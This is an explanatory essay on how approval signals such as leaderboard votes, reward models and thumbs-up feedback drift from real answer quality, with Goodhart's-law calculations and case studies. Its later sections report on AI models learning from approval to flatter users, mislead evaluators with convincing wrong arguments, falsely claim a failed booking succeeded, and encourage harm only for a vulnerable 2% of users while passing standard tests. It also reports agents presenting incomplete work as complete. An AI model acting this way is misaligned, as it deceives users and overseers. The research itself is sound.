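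LMSYS put the features on a common scale, and length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against an answer from an equally strong model.

| Model | Original rank | After correcting for length | After correcting for formatting | After correcting for both |
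|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places in the table, even though the coefficients for formatting are small when the regression also includes length. This is because longer answers usually contain more formatting. When the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include some of length's effect, and the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

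LMSYS warns that the correction is observational. An answer may be longer because it includes a step the user needed, and style control then removes real quality from the score. It also can't correct for features that nobody measured. LMArena later added a similar correction for emotional tone, after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive.

The corrections also don't transfer easily from one kind of use to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 the operators left style control out of the default search ranking. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons and found two new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases.

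### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. The version that people could download was a different one. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced both statements on his blog (Willison, 2025).

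LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

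The gap between the two versions suggests that a developer can greatly raise a model's rank by tuning it for voters. It doesn't show that the experimental version gave less useful answers, because both results come from votes. To find out whether it did, someone would have had to check both versions' answers or watch people use them.

### Testing many versions in private

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. The companies could see how each variant scored before deciding which one to release, and the site never published the other scores.

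The highest score among several variants is inflated, even if all the variants are equally good, because chance has usually raised it. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. As LMArena replied, chance could easily produce a 17-point difference, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that chance.

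The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated it and give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena itself estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores would on average be about 14 points too high (2.25 standard errors), equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. With 1,000 votes, the excess would be about 25 points.

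New votes remove this excess, since a variant that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again. They don't remove a real difference in how much voters like the variants. LMArena considers that a benefit, because testing helps companies find their best models. But if the variants differ mainly in tone and formatting, a company could test 27 of them and learn only which style voters prefer.

Singh, Nan and colleagues also trained the same small model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from users. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

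LMArena objected that an AI judge, not people, decided the ArenaHard results. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence about votes, although ArenaHard's model rankings closely match LMArena's. The model may also have become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which would be a real improvement for those users.

Neither side is disinterested. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

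### What Arena has changed

The operators said they had published their testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could use it. Willison thought the main problem was that companies could pick their best variant and keep the other scores secret, and he was disappointed that the operators' first response did not address this.

Since September 2025, the site has marked scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also requires companies that offer a model on the site before its general release to confirm that the public will get the same model. That addresses the Llama 4 problem, but companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately.

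In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations and gave accuracy a default weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that users have to switch this ranking on. Two weeks later, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company introduced a ranking in which reward models trained on past votes judge new models. This ranking is further removed from outcomes.

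Arena launched a separate leaderboard in June 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software. It randomly assigns a model to each session and records what happens, rather than asking users to choose between two answers. The first version combined five signals: whether the user marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent fixed mistakes when corrected, how quickly it recovered from command-line errors, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

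Two of these signals rewarded the wrong thing. The correction score counted only what a model did after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. The command-line score gave no credit to models that avoided errors altogether. Arena revised both scores in the autumn of 2026.

A user's report of success is better evidence of usefulness than a preference between two texts, because the user has seen the result. But it still measures approval. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a user who doesn't notice may mark the task a success.

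### How well votes match correct answers

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models by how often they answered benchmark questions correctly. The coding questions included repairing bugs in real software and completing tasks on a command line, so this ranking partly measures task completion. The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, compared the results with Arena's matching public leaderboards. The rank correlations were 0.76 for coding, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.70 for other subjects.

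Under the formula used earlier for O'Keefe's review, these correlations mean that ranking two models by votes and by correctness gives the same order about 75% to 78% of the time. But with only 18 models, the 95% confidence interval for the coding correlation is wide, from roughly 0.45 to 0.9. The models also ranged from small, cheap ones to some of the strongest available in the spring of 2026, and votes probably do worse at separating the top few, where companies compete hardest.

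Some of the disagreement may arise because benchmark questions differ from what people ask on Arena, rather than because voters judge badly. Correctness is also only part of what makes an answer useful, since a student may well learn more from the clearer of two correct proofs. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) looked at mathematics questions where users chose a winner even though both answers were correct, and concluded that the style of explanation influenced their choices. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall on the site but first for mathematics, where it was fourth for accuracy.

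Users may find longer work harder to compare. In *DSArena* (2026), people compared AI agents' data analyses and gave reasons for 1,751 of their choices. They cited completeness for 61% of these and accuracy for 48%. Users can easily see that one report has more sections and charts than another, but checking the numbers may require repeating the analysis. The stated reasons don't show whether users were right about which analyses were more accurate.

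### Programmers' preferences and their productivity

The comparison is more direct in programming, where researchers can measure how much work people get done. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers solved tasks with help from models of varying strength, including GPT-4o and the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied code from its chat replies, and treated both as signs of preference.

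In one study, models with higher benchmark scores tended to make programmers more productive, but signs that programmers preferred a model's suggestions did not reliably track productivity. A programmer might accept a suggestion because it looks right and then spend ten minutes fixing it. The study covered only a few models, all now very old, so a moderate relationship between preference and productivity is still possible.

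A year later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether programmers could tell if AI was saving them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one.

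| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. They had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their records. Experts in economics and machine learning had also expected AI to save a lot of time.

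This is strong evidence that satisfied users can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or slows them down. It is weaker evidence about Arena's rankings, because the developers compared working with and without AI rather than comparing two models. People who misjudge how much time AI saves could still pick the better of two assistants. Becker and colleagues also caution that these developers knew their projects unusually well and that the result may not apply elsewhere or to later models.

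METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (95% confidence interval for the change in time, −38% to +9%) and by 4% for new participants (−15% to +9%).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too small, because some developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

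In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that take 100 minutes each with or without AI, and one that takes 120 minutes with AI and 1,200 without. AI would cut the total time from 2,100 minutes to 1,020, or by 51%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the experiment finds no effect. In METR's experiment, developers' enthusiasm for AI interfered with measuring how much it sped them up. METR thinks that developers in early 2026 were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more.

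Asking people instead avoids this problem but brings back the original one. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard of little use. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study.

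### When preference is what matters

If someone asks for a birthday poem or a logo, the only outcome to check may be whether they are happy with it, and their choice between two versions measures that.

It still matters whose choices the evaluator counts. Arena's video leaderboards used to include votes from people who hadn't written the prompt. Since March 2026, Arena has counted only votes from the prompt's writer, which makes sense if the purpose is to give people the videos they asked for.

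Averages can also hide differences in taste. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a service that generates answers from ten models and shows each user the one that suits them best. Users would prefer that answer to the most popular model's answer 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a service that considered the prompt but not the user's tastes. The personalised service also chose models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 points instead of 70. These win rates are predictions from a statistical model, not real votes, but they suggest that no single ranking can identify the best model for everyone.

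Many requests involve both taste and function. A shop owner who asks an AI to design a website is the right judge of whether it looks good, but customers still have to be able to pay. An evaluator could score the design by the owner's preference and separately test whether the checkout works.

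## Why does selecting hard on approval widen the gap?

Ranking models by Arena votes gives roughly the same order as ranking them by correct answers, which may be good enough for comparing existing models. But developers also use approval to decide what a model will say. They can have it write 100 answers to a prompt and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, or train it until it usually writes answers like that one. The harder they select, the further approval tends to pull ahead of quality. This growing gap is *drift*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

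### Picking the most approved of many texts

Suppose quality and approval follow a bivariate normal distribution across the texts a model might write, with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A text with approval *a* then has an expected quality of ρ*a*. If an evaluator picks the most approved of *n* texts, its expected approval is

E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

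and its expected quality is ρ times that. Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of texts with approval below *x*. The formula covers every case in which one text has approval *x* and the other *n* − 1 have less. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a version for any rank and shows how to compute it.

The table uses a correlation of 0.25, which matches O'Keefe's 58%, and one of 0.85, from the ratings of learning in the petition experiments.

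| Texts to choose from | Expected approval | Expected quality if ρ = 0.25 | Expected quality if ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 2.76 |

If approval and quality have a correlation of 0.25, the gap between them for the most approved text grows from about 0.4 standard deviations when choosing from two texts to 2.4 when choosing from 1,000. The most approved of 1,000 texts is then, on average, slightly worse than the best of three chosen by quality. With a correlation of 0.85, it is about as good as the best of 200.

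In this simple case, selecting harder on approval never lowers quality, but approval becomes a poor guide to which of the selected texts are better. Within the 1% of texts with the most approval, a correlation of 0.85 between approval and quality shrinks to about 0.45, and one of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.08. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that the correlation among the top texts approaches zero as selection gets stricter, even as their average quality keeps rising. The paper calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

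A reward model that predicts ordinary choices well may therefore still be a poor target for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test and the results of training with that reward model as separate measurements.

### When a popular trait costs quality

Selecting for approval can improve quality even when some traits win approval and make a text worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi write approval as quality plus an error, where quality has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*. If quality and error are jointly normal, each extra point of approval among the top texts comes with about (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points of quality. A trait that raises approval but lowers quality makes *c* negative. But *a* + *c* is the covariance between quality and approval, so selection still improves quality if the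 two were positively correlated to begin with.

Quality can fall if the trait's harm grows faster than its appeal. In an invented example, an answer has two independent traits, substance and confidence, each with a standard normal distribution. Approval is their sum. Quality is substance minus 0.4 times the square of confidence, so moderate confidence lowers quality a little and extreme confidence lowers it a lot. Approval and quality correlate at 0.62 across all answers, which looks respectable. The table compares the quality an evaluator would predict from that correlation with the actual quality, relative to the average answer.

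| Answers to choose from | Quality the correlation predicts | Actual expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | −1.10 |

The winning answer's quality peaks when the evaluator chooses from about 20 answers. With a million, the winner is much worse than an answer picked at random. An evaluator who compared approval and quality in a few hundred ordinary answers would see little sign of this, because extremely confident answers are rare among them.

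### When something other than quality has a heavy tail

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Karma probably has one, since a few enormous scores dominated the averages in Glenski and Weninger's Reddit data.

On a hypothetical site, a text's votes equal its quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. One text in 10,000 also gets a celebrity's endorsement, regardless of quality, and gains thousands to millions of votes. Among 100 texts, the one with the most votes has an expected quality of about 99. Among 10,000, that expected quality falls to 68, because an endorsed text usually gets the most votes. Among 100,000, it falls to 50, the same as for a text picked at random. Yet an evaluator who checked 300 texts would most likely find no endorsements and a perfect correlation between votes and quality. Taking logarithms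 of the votes, as Askell and colleagues did, wouldn't change which text ranks first.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for errors that are independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, ever stricter selection brings expected quality back to the average of unselected texts. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. The results differ because, when the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error and ordinary quality.

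Selecting hard on a proxy can fail even when the proxy correlates closely with quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated what happens when quality has a maximum and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection tightened, quality first rose, then fell back to the unselected average, although its correlation with the proxy across all options was above 0.99. Their rule of thumb for such cases is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation, or the top 14% when ρ is 0.99. This is too cautious as general advice, because it assumes a heavy tail that an evaluator's errors may not have.

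The result is worse if low-quality texts have the most unpredictable approval. Suppose outrageous posts usually flop, but a few get more votes than any sensible post. Selecting the posts with the most votes then favors outrageous ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which expected quality falls without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. In a related example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality falls to its minimum.

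### When a model writes texts unlike those people rated

Best-of-*n* selection can only find texts that a model already writes occasionally. Training can also make rare kinds of text common, including kinds unlike any of the rated texts that the reward model learned from.

Suppose people rated answers of 50 to 300 words, and each extra 100 words raised the average rating by one point because longer answers explained more. A reward model that learned this as a straight line would score a 2,000-word answer 17 points above a 300-word one, although most readers would prefer the shorter answer. The ratings were accurate and the line fitted them well, but the model applied it to answers much longer than any that people had rated.

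### Four types of Goodhart's law

These failures fit the classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The examples in the table apply it to approval.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors | The winner of 100 answers happened to get generous raters |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at the extremes | Confidence appeals to readers until it becomes false certainty |
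| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Thorough answers are long, but padding doesn't make an answer thorough |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A company tunes a special version of its model to please voters |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional type unavoidable, since every inexact measure has errors. The best-of-*n* table shows only this type. Heavy tails are also regressional in that selection picks out errors, but their basic model has normally distributed errors, so it doesn't include a return to average quality. The overconfident answers and the 2,000-word answer are extremal. If a writer adds confidence or length to win votes, the failure is also causal.

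*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest is probably not the best. A team that knows how weak the correlation is can lower its expectations accordingly. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, according to the paper, because behaviour changes sharply once selection becomes strong enough.

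### Over-optimisation curves

To measure how quality changes under selection, researchers need a huge number of quality judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by replacing people with a reward model:

1. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
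3. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score, either by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher scores.
5. They checked what happened to the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of *n* answers, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score is approximately

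best of *n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers, with a gold score of 1.0. At 60,000 answers, the gold score is down to about 0.66.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much stronger support than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

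"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α as partly reflecting regressional errors and β as mostly reflecting extremal ones. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, so something else must have caused the fall. The paper argues that adversarial effects probably played no part, because its models, now very old, were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

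The gold standard is also the experiment's main weakness. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy's top-scoring one was "A sponge", which is correct. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48), which looks like drift. Among 30,000, however, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

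The experiment therefore measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people need. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and also warn that reward models' scores are correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, the experiment can't detect the error. For models trained on people's approval, the total gap could be larger than these curves suggest.

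### Did heavy tails cause the fall?

Developers often try to limit drift by penalising a model for moving too far from its original answers, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails. A model could answer normally almost every time and very occasionally produce a text with an extremely high score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while the divergence stayed close to zero and its answers were no more useful than before.

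They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model to see whether real reward models have this weakness. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only 0.026, while greatly increasing divergence. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because they tested only two fairly small reward models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

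If Gao and colleagues' proxies also had light-tailed errors, heavy tails can't explain the falling gold scores. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depended on quality, because the features a proxy overrated most also lowered the gold score. In the invented example of overconfident answers, the errors also come from the trait that lowers quality. Heavy tails may be a bigger danger for an evaluator who selects directly on karma or likes.

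### What later experiments confirm and revise

The rise and fall also appears in some methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, which is still a form of approval. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

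A test with checkable answers is more convincing than one with a gold score, because accuracy doesn't depend on another model's scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used reward models to pick the best of *N* solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy rose and then fell as *N* grew. When the researchers penalized unfamiliar answers, accuracy kept improving, which fits the extremal explanation.

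Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as choosing among independent normal draws, much like the best-of-*n* calculation above, but with only a limited number of comparisons to go on. They prove that the expected gain in quality is at most

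σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the term for data, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation.

Under this rule, the possible gain grows very slowly with more data. If we ignore *p* and the other constants, doubling the gain possible with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons (600⁴). Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score that each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest proxies, ln *M* fitted about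 equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Their gold standard was still a model, and they reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model to write better ones.

Developers can also retrain the reward model in rounds, each time collecting new ratings of the model's latest answers. If α and β stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount, whether from one to two or from ten to twenty. Retraining corrects the reward model where it has misjudged what raters like, but if raters prefer a confident wrong answer, retraining on their new ratings will reinforce that preference.

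## What happened when models were trained on approval?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users even when they are wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

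OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this change and others, such as changes to the model's use of memory, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

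A modest change in weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. In an invented example, a correct but unwelcome answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while an agreeable answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up count for 20% of the reward and the primary signal for the rest, the correct answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. If thumbs-up count for 40%, the agreeable answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. With these scores fixed, the order reverses when the weight on thumbs-up passes about 29%.

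Before the launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between answers, and usage, so this test mostly measured approval of a model that had been trained partly on approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

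The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight.

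OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction a lot of weight. Long-term satisfaction is still approval, but it comes from people who have had time to find out whether the advice worked. OpenAI didn't say in either statement that it would stop training on thumbs-up data. It still described the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

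The company's early account of its own mistake contains no figures, and several changes happened at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. The account still shows that a developer can get good results on the usual approval tests and release a model that it soon considers worse than the old one.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both approval and correctness before and after training. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a benchmark.

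The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs on their own test cases. All the evaluators earned more when they were right, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. They chose this stand-in because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Passing the two tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated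 with each other (0.63). Evaluators' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at 0.49.

In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved | Extra approvals of wrong outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 8.4 |
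| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 10.8 |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.4 |

The calculation assumes that correctness stayed the same. An extra approval of a wrong output then adds one approval and one error, while an extra approval of a correct output adds one approval and removes one error. The rise in wrong approvals is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and errors. With the Arena reward, that is (9.4 + 7.4) / 2, or 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the second reward, the rise in wrong approvals is larger than the total rise in approval, so evaluators approved fewer correct answers than before. Their error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

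The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students evaluating them had to rely more on their own test cases, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the evaluator spotted the fault in the program written before training, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the fault in the one written after training, which passed only 26.8%.

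Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. These models gave more correct outputs and misled evaluators much less, so the training method wasn't the problem. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the model's choice of answer, so its explanations didn't become more convincing. A developer who compared the models by approval alone might have rejected the more accurate ones.

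The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to depend on the model's argument. The experiment is a better guide to quick ratings than to careful expert review. The programming result is also fairly weak statistically (p = 0.049), since only ten people judged the programs.

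### Users who reward the wrong behaviour

Chatbot users reveal more about themselves than anonymous evaluators do, and a model can learn which users reward which answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now a very old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

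In one scenario, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to provide it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behave normally with everyone else. Some invented numbers show why average approval favours this:

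| | Thumbs-up from the 2% | Thumbs-up from the 98% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2% only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

A developer who saw the overall rate rise from 79.2% to 80.2% would probably take it for an ordinary improvement.

Standard tests didn't reliably catch the problem. After training, the models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and with 2% of users affected there was no difference. When another language model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model in the booking scenario stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of making one, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough.

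Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users would give such feedback. In the main version, the user profiles also included a clue that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed it. The experiment does show that a small group of users can teach a model harmful behaviour that hardly affects its average ratings.

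### Flattering advice and damaged relationships

Experiments with real people have found a milder conflict between approval and outcomes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third.

In the first two experiments in the table, participants imagined being in a conflict from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They read a reply that either supported their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict that they were in the wrong. In the last experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies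 with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined conflict, labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | Higher |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by ratings or expected repeat use would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise. Neither using a neutral tone nor labelling the advice as AI-generated clearly weakened the effect on people's judgements.

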